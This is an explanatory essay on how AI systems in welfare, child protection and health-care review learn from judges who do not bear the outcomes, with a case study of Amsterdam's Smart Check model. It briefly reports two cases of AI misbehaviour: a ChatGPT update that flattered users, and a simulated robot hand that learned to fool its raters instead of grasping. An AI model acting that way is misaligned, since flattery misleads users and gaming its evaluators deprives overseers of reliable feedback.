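# The gap between feedback providers and affected people in institutional AI decisions

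## Who gives the feedback and who is affected

Welfare offices, child protection agencies, employers and courts use artificial intelligence (AI) in decisions about individuals. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (Pandey and Saxena, 2026) mentions American systems that affect whether a family gets food assistance, whether a child stays at home and whom the police watch. Such systems depend on human judgment throughout. People choose what the system should predict, past human decisions often serve as training examples, and other people check whether the output looks right. A *feedback provider* is anyone whose judgments, labels, ratings or recorded decisions help to train, tune or evaluate an AI system.

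The *decision subject* is the person the institution makes a decision about, such as a benefit applicant or a defendant. The term *affected people* also covers others who bear the result, such as the children of a parent who loses a benefit. Someone who rates a chatbot's answer to their own question is both the feedback provider and the affected person. In a welfare office these are usually different people, and the system learns from the feedback provider, who does not have to live with the outcome.

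An *annotator* labels examples or compares outputs for training or evaluation, usually for pay. An *operator* is the employee or official who uses the system's output to decide about someone else. *Legally-Informed Explainable AI* (Mansi, Karusala and Riedl, 2025) calls operators "decision makers" and describes them as buffers between an AI recommendation and more vulnerable people. How much protection they provide varies. Physicians owe their patients a legal duty, while people who process loan or housing applications owe the applicants less. Ordinary chatbot use has no operator, since the answer goes straight to the person who asked.

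### The steps at which judgment enters

In one invented case, a tenant asks a chatbot to help her write to her landlord about a broken boiler. In another, a man applies to his city for income support, and the city uses a model to score whether an investigator should review his application before paying him. Amsterdam developed a system for roughly this purpose.

Someone first has to choose the system's target. For the chatbot, the company does this. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists what the company considers when it trains ChatGPT, including whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with its written rules for the model, and whether users like them. These aims can conflict, and the company sets the weights that affect the letter the tenant receives. For the benefit model, officials choose the target. They might have the score predict that an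 investigator will find an error in the application, or that the applicant is claiming less than the law allows. The second choice would put different people at the front of the queue, with much better results for them.

Next come labelled examples. A *label* is the recorded answer that a system learns to reproduce. For a chatbot, people write good answers to sample requests. Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors for their work on InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, and the contractors' answers went into a first dataset of about 13,000 prompts. The city need not hire anybody. Its labels are already in the archive, where caseworkers noted years ago which applications were "worth investigating". Those caseworkers were just getting through their files and had no idea that they were teaching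 a machine, but they are feedback providers all the same. The new applicant bears the result of judgments they made about strangers. (The archive also has holes, because an office learns of errors only in the files it opened. This is the problem of *selective labels*.)

Chatbots then go through *preference training*, which adjusts a model so that it produces the outputs people chose in comparisons. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). An annotator reads several answers to the same request, between four and nine in the InstructGPT work, and ranks them. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such rankings to give any answer a score that predicts what annotators would prefer. The chatbot then writes new answers, the reward model scores them without a human needing to read them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

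Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, adds that when several annotators rank the same answers, somebody must decide how to combine their rankings, by majority or in some other way, a step that is easy to overlook. Ouyang and colleagues mostly avoided the question by giving each comparison to a single contractor, which was cheaper, although their contractors agreed only about 73% of the time. In a later variant, a language model ranks the answers, sometimes by applying written principles, in which case much of the human judgment lies with whoever wrote the principles.

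A benefit model can learn directly from its labels, without comparisons. The city's work may still involve preference training elsewhere, for example if it uses a language model to draft its letters. Caseworkers would choose the drafts they prefer, and the applicant would have to understand the letter.

Someone must decide how high a score has to be before an application is flagged. Suppose that 1,000 applications arrive and 50 of them contain serious errors. With a strict cut-off, the model flags 40 applications, 20 of them correctly. The other 20 are *wrongful flags*, which fall on people who did nothing to warrant them, and 30 errors are missed. With a looser cut-off, it flags 150 applications, 40 of them correctly, so there are 110 wrongful flags and only 10 missed errors. The model can't determine which cut-off is better. The manager who chooses will consider the budget and how many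 investigators are free, while the wrongly flagged applicants will wait for their money. Chatbots have thresholds too. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) points out that human judgments also underlie safety classifiers, the filters that separate acceptable text from harmful text. Company staff decide how suspicious a request must look before the filter blocks it, and a tenant who wants help with an angry but harmless letter may be refused.

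The next stage is evaluation. OpenAI describes using test datasets, trials by its own experts, safety tests and finally a trial with a small number of users, whose ratings and usage it compares. People like the tenant therefore get a say, but only late in the process. The city would probably compare the model's flags with what investigators found, and ask caseworkers whether the flags make sense. An applicant who went through a pointless investigation could tell the city how it affected him, but only if someone asked.

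The last step is correction after release. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) examines 32 products that asked users for feedback on AI features. Common faults were feedback tools that were hard to find and wording that was hard to understand. Where users do respond, their ratings can change the model. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, after using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward signal in training. The updated model began to flatter users and to validate their doubts and anger. OpenAI thinks that the ratings contributed, along with other changes. Some of its expert testers had felt that something was off, but the users in the trial liked the model and the company released it. It started withdrawing the update within days. A system can therefore go wrong even when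 the people who rate it are the people it affects.

In the benefits case, the applicant may appeal and the operator may overrule the score. Either can correct one decision, but the next version of the model learns from the correction only if someone at the city also changes the label.

Even with chatbots, the people who rate answers are often not the people affected by them, because paid annotators often rate answers to other people's requests. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to infer what the user had wanted, but acknowledged that the contractors could guess wrong because they couldn't see where an answer would end up. In the tenant's case, someone who has never seen the flat may have helped decide how a good letter to a landlord should sound.

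### Interests, knowledge and the power to complain or leave

When the tenant rates her own letter, she wants it to work, she knows the facts about the boiler, and she can go elsewhere if the chatbot is useless. In institutions, the person who judges the output may lack that motive, that knowledge, or that freedom to leave.

One obvious difference between feedback providers and affected people is their interests. A caseworker may want to help an applicant but still prefer caution, for fear of approving an application that later makes the news. Similarly, Mansi and colleagues review evidence that physicians who worry about malpractice suits order more tests and procedures, which raises costs for patients without seeming to improve their care. Those physicians have a legal duty to the patient. When the operator works for an insurer or a landlord, their interests are likely to diverge further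 from the decision subject's.

People who give feedback may not know the circumstances of the people affected, even when their interests agree. The caseworker sees three deposits in the applicant's account but doesn't know, as the applicant does, that they were a loan from his sister. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of how this affects training. Human raters watched flat images of a simulated robotic hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The hand learned to place itself between the viewer and the object, because the raters, though they had no bad motives, could not tell from that angle whether it had grasped the object.

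Decision subjects also seldom know much about the system. In *Information That Matters* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2024), 24 people questioned a researcher about one of two systems before deciding whether it should go into use. They were recruited through a job agency and an apartment complex that mostly houses retirees. Those who saw high risks wanted to know why anyone would deploy the system, while those who saw low risks asked how it worked. This is a small interview study, but it suggests that a technical explanation may not answer the questions that worried people have.

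The third difference is the power to complain or leave. The tenant can press thumbs-down or switch to a competitor, and a company that loses enough users will notice. The applicant cannot take his claim to a competing welfare office, and he can appeal only if he knows there is something to appeal against. Mansi and colleagues note that housing applicants may never learn that an algorithm violated their rights, that people may accept a decision out of fear or a sense of obligation, and that even their lawyers may be unable to audit the system. If few people complain, the institution may wrongly assume that they are satisfied.

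These gaps need different remedies. A caseworker who once lived on benefits may know a good deal about an applicant's circumstances, but that doesn't give the applicant any power to object. Coyne distinguishes three roles that annotators can have. They may extend the designers' own judgment to more cases, supply evidence the designers lack, or have authority, which means that their choice counts because of whom they represent, even if the designers disagree. Applicants who tell an agency what its files leave out are supplying evidence, but they have authority only if the agency has to act on their answers.

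### Affected people may want different things

So far the applicant has stood for everyone affected by a decision, which is too simple. In a hypothetical child welfare case, a neighbour reports a family, a model scores the report, and an official must decide whether to send an investigator. The mother wants to be left alone. Her fourteen-year-old son may want the same, or may badly want somebody to come, or may want help at home but dread a foster placement. His little sister cannot say what she wants. If the report is baseless, a visit hurts all of them. If it is true and nobody comes, the children suffer. Mother and son could therefore disagree about how high a score should lead to a visit, even though both are affected. The mother is also far more likely than her son to attend a public meeting about the model.

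Ouyang and colleagues accept that no single language model can match everyone's preferences at once. Involving "the affected" therefore means choosing among them.

### Participatory design and the ladder of participation

*Participatory design* means designing a system together with the people who will use it or be affected by it. *Participatory Design* (Kuhn and Winograd, 1996) traces the field to Norway in the early 1970s, where the computer scientist Kristen Nygaard worked with the Iron and Metalworkers Union. Their work helped bring about a national agreement on unions' right to take part in decisions about new workplace technology. In Sweden, the DEMOS project, sponsored by the trade union federation, sent researchers to workplaces including a locomotive repair shop, where union members disliked a new computer-based planning system. The dispute began over how many minutes each task should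 take, but after working with the researchers, the members concluded that the real problem was the system's assumptions that the work needed little skill and that planning was management's job. The union did its own study of production planning and used the findings to bargain. A later project, UTOPIA, began in 1981 as an initiative of the Nordic graphic workers' unions (Bødker, Ehn and colleagues, 2000, *Co-operative Design*). It built software for laying out newspaper pages, and workers tried out rough mock-ups before the real system existed.

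Ehn took part in the research he describes in *Scandinavian Design*, and he says openly that the researchers took sides. They rejected the idea that conflicts at work are misunderstandings that good analysis can clear up. It is less certain how much power the workers gained. Kuhn and Winograd credit labour agreements with giving them significant control over the outcome. Ehn is less positive about the Swedish codetermination law of 1977, which required employers to negotiate with the union before major changes but let them decide if the talks failed. He reports that many union members were disappointed.

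Still, unlike a benefit applicant, the workers used the systems themselves, knew the work, and had an organisation that did not depend on the employer's goodwill. Pandey and Saxena argue that participatory design lost this independent power when it moved to North America and became a design method. In AI, institutions often invite public feedback but keep the decisions for themselves, according to *The urban right to AI* (2026).

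Such differences are usually measured against a scale from American city politics. *A Ladder Of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) draws on federal urban renewal and anti-poverty programmes, one of which Arnstein had advised, and ranks participation by how much power citizens have over the result. On the lowest two of its eight rungs, manipulation and therapy, officials use meetings to win citizens' support or to "cure" them. Arnstein classes the next three rungs as tokenism, because officials inform citizens, consult them, or placate them with advisory seats, and then decide as they like. Citizens have real power on the top three rungs: partnership, where they can negotiate; delegated power, where they hold most of the votes; and citizen control.

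She complains that officials ignore the answers people give in consultations, and also that people may answer without knowing their options. Survey after survey had found that poor mothers most wanted playgrounds for small children. She writes that most of them didn't know what else was on offer, and that they might have ranked playgrounds lower had they known that free health insurance was possible.

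Arnstein called the ladder a simplification and noted that neither the powerless nor the powerful are a uniform group. The ladder also measures only how much power citizens have. Citizens in full control could still choose a bad threshold, or one that suits parents better than children.

A coarser division is often enough for AI systems. In *consultation*, affected people give advice that the institution may disregard. In *binding participation*, the institution must either complete a participation process before it acts or follow the result of that process. The second duty is considerably stronger. Sweden's 1977 law imposed only the first, because the employer had to negotiate before acting but did not need the union's consent.

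## What a system learns when its judges do not bear the result

When a benefits investigator marks a file "worth investigating", they are judging how likely the application is to contain an error and, perhaps without thinking about it, how much it matters if the investigation finds nothing. A model trained on these marks learns both judgments.

### Whose costs set the threshold

We can separate the two judgments with a simple calculation. If a justified investigation is worth 1 unit, a wrongful one is worth −c units, and leaving the file alone is worth 0, then an investigation has an expected value of p − (1 − p)c, where p is the probability of a real error. Investigating is better than leaving the file alone when p > c/(1 + c).

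Suppose the office counts only its own staff time, at 0.1 units per wrongful investigation. Its threshold is then 0.1/1.1, or about 9%. Suppose also that waiting for the rent money, hunting for bank statements and worrying amount to 2 units for the applicant. An office that counted both the staff time and the burden on the applicant would use c = 2.1 and investigate only above 2.1/3.1, or about 68%. An applicant with a 30% chance of an error would be investigated under the first rule but paid without an investigation under the second, even though the applicant and the model are the same.

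In the earlier example of 1,000 applications, the strict cut-off flagged 40 applications, 20 of them correctly, and the looser one flagged 150, 40 of them correctly. If the office counts only its own costs, the strict cut-off gains 18 units and the looser one gains 29. If it also counts the applicants' costs, the strict cut-off loses 22 units and the looser one loses 191, so the office would do better to investigate nobody until it had a more accurate model.

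Nobody has to choose the 9% deliberately. Over the years, investigators who bear only the 0.1 will mark many 30% cases "worth investigating", and a model trained on their marks will score those cases highly. Even if a conscientious manager later sets a strict cut-off, the score will still predict how willing investigators were to open a file rather than the chance of an error.

The figure of 2 units is an estimate, and an applicant with savings would lose less than one without. Counting affected people can also lower the threshold. In child protection, for example, a justified investigation may be worth far more to the child than to the agency. If it is worth b instead of 1, the threshold becomes c/(b + c), which drops to about 34% when b = 4 and c = 2.1.

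### When refusals pay

The invented office merely overlooks consequences that it doesn't bear. Some reviewers have a direct financial interest in refusing. In January 2026 Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, began a pilot called WISeR in six states. Doctors there must either ask a private company to approve certain procedures, such as steroid injections into the spine, in advance or have the company review the bill before Medicare pays it. The companies may use AI in these reviews. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, offered them a percentage of the savings from their work (*Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)*, 2025).

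CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* describes how CMS calculates a company's payment. When the company refuses a request, CMS starts from the average amount that Medicare spends on the procedure in that region. It applies a discount and the company's payment rate, then adjusts the result for the accuracy and speed of the company's reviews. When the company refuses a bill after treatment, the calculation starts from the amount that Medicare would have paid. The company earns nothing for approvals. By contrast, CMS pays the reviewing costs of the contractors who ordinarily review Medicare claims, according to *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a legal decision by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress.

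CMS has tried to make wrongful refusals unprofitable. A licensed clinician must confirm every refusal, and CMS audits the companies and cuts their pay for inaccurate decisions. Doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like, at the company's expense, and a company loses its payment if the doctor or patient wins an appeal. How well this works depends partly on how often doctors and patients challenge refusals. Suppose a refusal that stands earns the company 1 unit, and one that is overturned loses it 1 unit through extra work and lower quality scores. The company then loses an average of 0.8 units per wrongful refusal if doctors and patients get nine in ten overturned, but gains 0.8 if they get only one in ten overturned.

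The real figures are unknown, and in May 2026 GAO considered the effect on decisions still unclear. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* (Hanson, 2026) reports on letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies in the pilot's first three months. Most of the complaints concerned backlogs, missing paperwork and a portal that did not work, but in one letter CMS told the company responsible for Washington state that its "denial patterns" raised questions. The letters don't establish that any patient lost necessary treatment. The evidence of delay is stronger. In an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, procedures that used to take about two weeks to complete were taking four to eight weeks just to be approved, so even patients who got approval waited longer.

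### Pooling many people's ratings

Pooling feedback from many annotators might even out their individual biases. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the effect of pooling in a simplified model of preference training. The model describes each output by a list of features, which for a letter might include its length and tone. Each person gives every feature a positive or negative weight, and an output's value to that person is the weighted sum of its features (*linear utility*). If a person values output A at d units more than output B, and the system picks A with probability m, the person's expected gain over a coin flip between the two is d × (m − ½). The person's welfare is the average of this gain over all the choices the system will face. Total welfare is the sum of everyone's welfare, and a planner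 may count some people more than others by giving them a larger *welfare weight*.

Standard preference training fits a single model to all the labels, regardless of who supplied them. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the result has the same expected effect on everyone's welfare as a much cruder procedure, which picks one annotator at random for each query and does what that annotator would choose. Training settles when the model's predicted choices match the annotators' actual choices on average, with each comparison weighted by the features on which the two outputs differ. The effects match because welfare in this set-up depends on exactly that average.

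The proof assumes that the mix of queries is the same in use as in training, and that training has run until small adjustments no longer improve the fit. The step from choices to welfare also requires linear utilities. Real systems will break some of these conditions. An office could train a model on last year's letters and then use it for a new benefit. Developers also often push a model towards its highest-scoring answer, whereas the proof assumes that the model picks each output with its fitted probability. Even when the conditions hold, the match is only on average, so the trained model may treat a particular query quite differently from the random annotator.

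Suppose a welfare office has its caseworkers compare draft letters. Eight in ten prefer a brief letter, and the other two prefer one that explains the decision. A model trained on their pooled choices writes the brief letter 80% of the time. If the explanation is worth 5 units to an applicant, the applicant is on average 1.5 units worse off than if a coin flip chose the letter (−5 × 0.3). If the applicants had supplied the labels and all chosen the explanation, each would have been 2.5 units better off than with the coin flip.

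The only human input to the trained model is how often the annotators chose each output. Wojtowicz and colleagues do not discuss people who supply no labels, but we can infer from their result that these people count only so far as the annotators share their preferences, or choose as if they did. The applicants get an explanation one time in five because two caseworkers in ten like explanations. Recruiting more caseworkers won't help the applicants if the new caseworkers' preferences are split the same way.

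Even among annotators, a slight preference counts as much as a desperate one if everyone always picks the output they prefer. When a small group cares a great deal and a large majority leans weakly the other way, following a randomly chosen annotator can achieve almost none of the possible gain in total welfare. Wojtowicz and colleagues did not find this pattern in the four datasets they examined, covering kidney allocation, donated food, trolley problems and chatbot answers.

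Their remedy for people who do badly is a *welfare floor*, a minimum level for a person's welfare. The planner picks the model with the highest total welfare among those that respect every floor, if any model can. This is equivalent to raising the welfare weights of the people who would otherwise drop below their floors. In the letter example, a floor of zero for applicants means that they must do no worse than with a coin flip, so the model may write the brief letter at most half the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues also tried floors on the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared chatbot answers. Under pooled training, some of them did worse than with a coin flip. The floors limited these losses, but average welfare fell as the floors rose, because meeting the floors of a small number of people greatly reduced the welfare of others.

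A floor can apply to a group's average preference, so it could protect applicants who never labelled anything. But the planner would need to know which features of a decision matter to applicants, how much each matters relative to the others, and what mix of cases the system will face. The planner must also put different people's gains on one scale to add them up. The caseworkers' labels contain none of this about applicants, so the office would have to ask applicants or study their choices. The level of the floor also matters, because a coin flip may be a tolerable baseline for letters, but few applicants would feel protected by a promise to treat them no worse than random investigation would.

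### Asking about facts or about violations

An office that can't change who labels its files can still change the question it asks the labelers. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested how much the choice of question matters. They wrote four simple rules: a dress code, a school meal policy, a code for dogs in apartment buildings, and guidelines for online comments. Each rule prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each rule, they took 2,000 images or short texts and recruited annotators through an online work platform.

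One group of annotators never saw the rule and marked only whether each of the three features was present. The researchers counted a violation if an annotator marked any of them. Another group read the rule, said whether the item violated it, and then ticked the features that justified their answer. Twenty people in each group labelled every item.

The two procedures should logically give the same result, but the factual questions produced more violations in all four settings. The average share of annotators whose answers amounted to a violation was up to 8 percentage points higher for clothing and comments, and 15 to 20 points higher for meals and dogs. The two groups differed significantly on 3.5% of the comments, 37.8% of the meals, and about 63% of the meals whose features were in dispute. The difference remained when the researchers told a further group what the features were for, for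 instance that the clothes were for an office or school.

The models trained on factual answers were harsher as well. Balagopalan and colleagues compared each model's output with people's direct judgments on new items. In all four settings, the models trained on factual answers were less accurate than those trained on direct judgments, and they wrongly found more violations. Their accuracy fell about as much as if the researchers had corrupted 20 to 40% of the labels or thrown away 50 to 95% of the data.

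Annotators may use different thresholds for facts and violations because wrongly finding a violation may harm somebody, while getting a fact wrong only misdescribes a picture. They may treat both kinds of mistake alike when they answer factual questions, which corresponds to c = 1 and a threshold of 50%, but worry more about false accusations when they apply a rule. With c = 2, for example, the threshold would be 67%, and an annotator who was 60% sure would report the feature but not the violation. Balagopalan and colleagues propose this unequal weighting as one interpretation, but their experiment does not settle it. No one lost a job because of the annotators' judgments about pictures of clothing, so people who judge real cases might also behave differently.

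When an investigator at a benefits office ticks "undeclared deposit" on a checklist, the tick records only that the applicant did not declare a deposit. The investigator may not think the applicant broke a rule, or that a loan from the applicant's sister calls for an investigation. If a developer automatically converts such ticks into labels for violations or for cases to investigate, the resulting system may be harsher than the investigators.

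### Mistakes that leave no record

The arithmetic so far has assumed that the office knows which applications contained errors. In practice it has *selective labels*, because it records the outcome only for people who received a certain decision, here an investigation. Under the strict cut-off, the office investigates 40 of its 1,000 applications, and the full picture looks like this:

| | Error | No error |
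|---|---|---|
| Investigated | 20 | 20 |
| Not investigated | 30 | 930 |

The office sees only the top row. It can tell that half of its investigations were justified, but not that it missed 30 of the 50 errors, because the 960 files in the bottom row all look alike. If a developer labels those files "no error", the next model's training data will include 30 faulty applications marked as good ones.

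The gaps can also make one group look worse than another. Suppose two districts each have 500 applications and an error rate of 5%. Investigators open 200 files at random in the north and find ten errors, then open 20 in the south and find one. If the developer counts every unopened file as correct, the north appears to have ten times as many errors as the south. A model trained on those records will direct investigators back to the north, where they will find more errors.

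Which mistakes go unrecorded depends on the decision. In the table they are overlooked errors, while a wrongful investigation at least leaves a file. When an institution detains or refuses people, the harm to the decision subject often goes unrecorded. A court cannot observe whether a defendant it detained would have returned for trial, and an employer cannot observe how a rejected applicant would have done the job. If a company in the WISeR pilot wrongly refuses a request and the patient gives up, the refusal may look correct in the records unless an audit catches it. A model trained on uncontested refusals would reproduce the error.

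An office can learn about the bottom row by investigating a random sample of the files it did not flag. If it samples 95 of the 960, it should find about three errors, and it will also have investigated about 92 applicants whose files had no error. At 2 units each, those applicants bear a total burden of 184 units to improve the office's data. A quick check against records the office already holds would burden them less but also find fewer errors.

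### What an investigator's label can justify

Even with better records, the office would still have to decide how much weight to give an investigator's opinion. Coyne's distinction between extension, evidence and authority is about chatbot annotators, but it also applies to the label "worth investigating".

If the investigator's job is to apply the agency's judgment, the label shows what the managers would have decided if they had had time to read the file. The managers can test investigators against their own answers and overrule them whenever they disagree. Such labels can justify the claim that a model follows agency policy, but not the policy itself. If the agency ignores the burdens on applicants, the labels will omit them too, however many there are and however faithfully they follow the policy.

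An investigator's label is better evidence on some questions than on others. An investigator who has gone through the bank statements is well placed to say whether income is missing, but a label made before reading them is only a prediction. The investigator may also have no special knowledge of how badly a needless investigation hurts someone. Coyne draws on the philosophical view that often only people in the relevant situation can anticipate how a decision will harm them. That is a reason to seek a wide range of annotators, since a larger number of similar ones would miss the same harms.

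Authority is the hardest of the three to establish. On Coyne's account, a lone annotator has no authority. A group may have some if it is a random or representative selection of the population and the designers have consented to its authority. Investigators are employees the agency chose for their skills. They may well have the legal power to open a particular file, but that doesn't mean their old case notes should determine how much every future applicant's lost weeks count.

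An agency might blur these roles when it defends a model. Coyne warns about designers who advertise their annotators' independent judgment while having them apply the designers' own views. Responsibility then seems to pass to the annotators, though the designers still hold most of it. An agency would mislead people in the same way if it said its model "learned from experienced investigators" after training those investigators to use its own 9% threshold.

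Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate questions and choosing the right role for each. In a welfare office, investigators could estimate the chance of an error, applicants could give evidence about how a needless investigation harms them, and a body that answers to the public could set the threshold. This is in slight tension with Balagopalan and colleagues' conclusion that judging a violation does not divide neatly into finding facts and applying a rule. However, in their experiment a single "yes" from an annotator counted as a violation, with no allowance for doubt, and they accept that users might adjust a model trained on factual labels. A high, explicit threshold might remove the extra harshness, but this would need to be tested on real files.

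### The case for a detached judge

There is also a strong argument for separating the judge from the person a decision affects. Legal systems generally stop people from judging their own cases. An applicant who could set the threshold would be tempted to put it near 100%, and the cost of missed errors would fall on taxpayers and perhaps on other claimants. Someone with nothing to gain can weigh both sides. Wojtowicz and colleagues formalize this worry. In their model, when annotators choose somewhat inconsistently between outputs they value about equally, each can gain by exaggerating. A person who would honestly pick an output 60% of the time gets a result they prefer by picking it every time.

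The facts and norms experiment supports the reply. The annotators had no stake in the meals or the dogs, yet they gave the benefit of the doubt when the researchers asked them about a violation. An office might therefore get more lenient labels from the same detached investigators just by asking them whether a rule was violated.

When a judge weighs the consequences of a decision, it matters whether the judge really is detached. An investigator who answers to the office's budget is not, and neither is a company that earns money from refusals. The doctors who submit requests aren't neutral either, because Medicare pays them for each service, which CMS points out gives them a reason to provide more. A reviewer who earns the same either way seems preferable to both, and there is some evidence that such reviews can be harmless. Medicare's ordinary contractors review requests for regular non-emergency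 ambulance trips. When Medicare required advance approval for these trips, its spending on them fell, and CMS cites an evaluation that found no rise in emergency visits, hospital admissions or deaths. Even so, a neutral reviewer can't guess that a wrongful investigation does an applicant 2 units of harm and not 0.1, so the reviewer needs to hear from applicants, just as courts hear from the parties without letting them decide the case.

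Impartial annotators have no motive to exaggerate, but if they all misunderstand what applicants want, pooling their labels will not correct the misunderstanding. The motive to exaggerate also depends partly on how the procedure collects preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that people gain nothing by exaggerating if the procedure records only which option each person prefers, and if extra votes for an option never reduce its chances. Affected people voting under such a procedure would gain nothing by misreporting their preferences, although they would still be voting for their own interests.

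Using judges who have no stake in the result does not correct for selective labels, which exist only for the cases that were investigated. Even a fair judge who sees only those files will draw the wrong conclusions from them. Wrongful refusals in particular may be discovered only because the person refused had enough at stake to complain.

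## Screening welfare applications in Amsterdam

Between 2019 and 2023, Amsterdam developed Smart Check (*Slimme Check*), a real model of the kind used by the invented office. City investigators supplied its labels, and people applying for welfare would be harmed by its mistakes. The city knew that this was risky. It asked recipients and their advocates for advice, tested the model for bias and published a description of it, but still abandoned the project after a live trial.

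Much of what outsiders know comes from a joint investigation by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the project, largely from interviews, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* sets out the statistics. Privacy law barred the city from sharing applicants' records, so city staff ran the journalists' tests and sent back totals that the journalists could not check. The journalists saw no sign of tampering, but the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

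### Why the city wanted a model

Dutch welfare offices have a history of prying. In 1984 a single mother, Albine Grumböck, learned that a neighbour who worked for the local social service had been secretly noting visits from a male friend. The office cut her benefits, and she had to go to court to win them back. Until 2007 Amsterdam's policy was to visit every applicant's home. The city also used a Fraud Scorecard, which treated education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors. According to the trade union FNV's *Fraudescorekaart meldpunt*, people could be suspected just for having once worked as a builder or a hairdresser.

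The worst scandal broke in 2019, when it emerged that the national government had been using an algorithm to build risk profiles of parents who claimed childcare benefits. Over six years, officials had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Many families fell into debt, and the government resigned in 2021. In 2023, while Amsterdam was preparing its pilot, Lighthouse Reports found that Rotterdam's fraud model was biased against women, parents and people whose first language was not Dutch.

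Amsterdam's officials thought a model could screen welfare applications better than their own staff. A caseworker reads each application and sends suspicious ones to the enforcement department. Investigators there can ask for bank statements, summon the applicant to city hall and sometimes visit the home unannounced, and the applicant's money may be late while they investigate. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser and former fraud investigator, told journalists that more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In those cases, he said, the city may have "wrongly harassed people". The city wanted the model to do the initial screening instead of the caseworker, so that investigators would open fewer files but find errors in a larger share of them. In one internal document, the city projected that the model would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 residents out of debt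 collection.

### The model and its labels

Smart Check was an *explainable boosting machine*. This type of model learns a separate curve for each feature, and sometimes for pairs of features. To score an application, it adds the application's values on these curves and converts the total, t, into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^−t). Applications that scored above 0.56 went to enforcement.

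To take invented numbers, suppose that an applicant's many addresses contribute 0.5, an earlier spell on welfare contributes −0.4 and savings contribute 0.2. The total is 0.3, which gives a score of 0.57, so the model flags the application. Without the savings, the score would have been 0.52 and the application would have gone through. An official can therefore see which factor led to the flag, which is much harder with most machine-learning models. But the curves don't show whether the model *ought* to count several addresses against anybody, as it learned to do from its labels.

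The finished version had 15 features, including past benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. It left out gender, nationality and age, and also postal codes, which can stand in for ethnicity. The City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022) warns that this might not be enough, because a model can still disadvantage a group through innocent-looking features that are more common in that group. For example, someone who has recently arrived in the country may well have had more addresses than someone who grew up in Amsterdam.

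The labels came from about 3,400 past investigations by city staff. Each label recorded whether the file had been "worth investigating". Investigations could end in a rejection, a smaller benefit or a request to correct the paperwork, and somebody had to decide which results were serious enough to count. An investigation can probably establish a fact such as whether an account exists, but the label also depended on this judgment. The city admitted to Lighthouse Reports that its labelling was prone to subjective interpretation.

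The labels also covered only the files that caseworkers had sent to investigators, and caseworkers may have suspected some groups more readily than others. Sennay Ghebreab, who directs a University of Amsterdam laboratory that the city consulted, told the journalists that historical data would carry historical biases. No applicant had supplied any of the labels. If a pointless investigation had cost someone a month's rent money, the data showed only that the file had not been worth investigating.

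### What the Participation Council wanted

The city did put its plans to people who might face such an investigation. Its Participation Council (*Participatieraad*) had up to 15 members, including benefit recipients, advocates and representatives of interest groups, and could advise the city on welfare with or without a request. This was unusual. Kersing, in *The Digital Welfare State*, a 2026 thesis on Rotterdam, reports that Dutch municipalities do not actively inform recipients about projects that use their data or invite them to take part.

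City staff first presented Smart Check to the council in the autumn of 2021. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, they explained its purpose, its data and variables, the bias analysis and the effect on the department's work, and then took questions. Two more meetings followed. Anke van der Vliet, a council member who had campaigned for women on welfare since the late 1970s, said the members wanted to know whether the system would benefit them. She said they distrusted it from the start and everyone was against it.

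In March 2022 the council formally advised the city to stop. Some of its reasons concerned details of the model, such as the use of year of birth, which it considered discriminatory, but others would have applied to any version. The council wrote that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so running everybody's personal data through an algorithm was disproportionate. It also objected that the city was using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control.

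The city acted on the first kind of objection. It cut the number of variables and removed those that might discriminate, including age. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the team also took more care to show that it was using personal data responsibly. The city didn't follow the advice to stop. By then the council had ended its involvement, about six months after the first presentation.

Both sides had an arguable case on proportionality. The 3% figure covers only fraud, while the model also looked for honest errors that might later leave a recipient in debt to the city. Officials could also point out that caseworkers already read every application. But a low fraud rate means that nearly everyone the model scored had done nothing dishonest, and the council was speaking for those people. Its members also had practical worries. Henk Kroon, an advocate at the Amsterdam Welfare Association,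 feared that officials would hide behind "digital walls" and that applicants would find it even harder to get mistakes corrected.

Paul de Koning, the consultant who later managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have supported Smart Check. He said there was "too much emotion" in the group and that its members were afraid of another scandal. He may have been right, but that fear was reasonable after the childcare affair, and the council may simply have disagreed with the project. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte had all approved it, though none of them would be affected by it as welfare applicants. The council was only consulted, so the city was free to go ahead without its support (a later section discusses Oakland, where participation is binding).

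### Who the first model treated unfairly

In May 2022 the city's data team ran the first model on applications from the previous year. Investigators checked the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Men were 14% more likely than women to be wrongly flagged, people without Dutch citizenship 30% more likely than citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as likely as those with a Western one.

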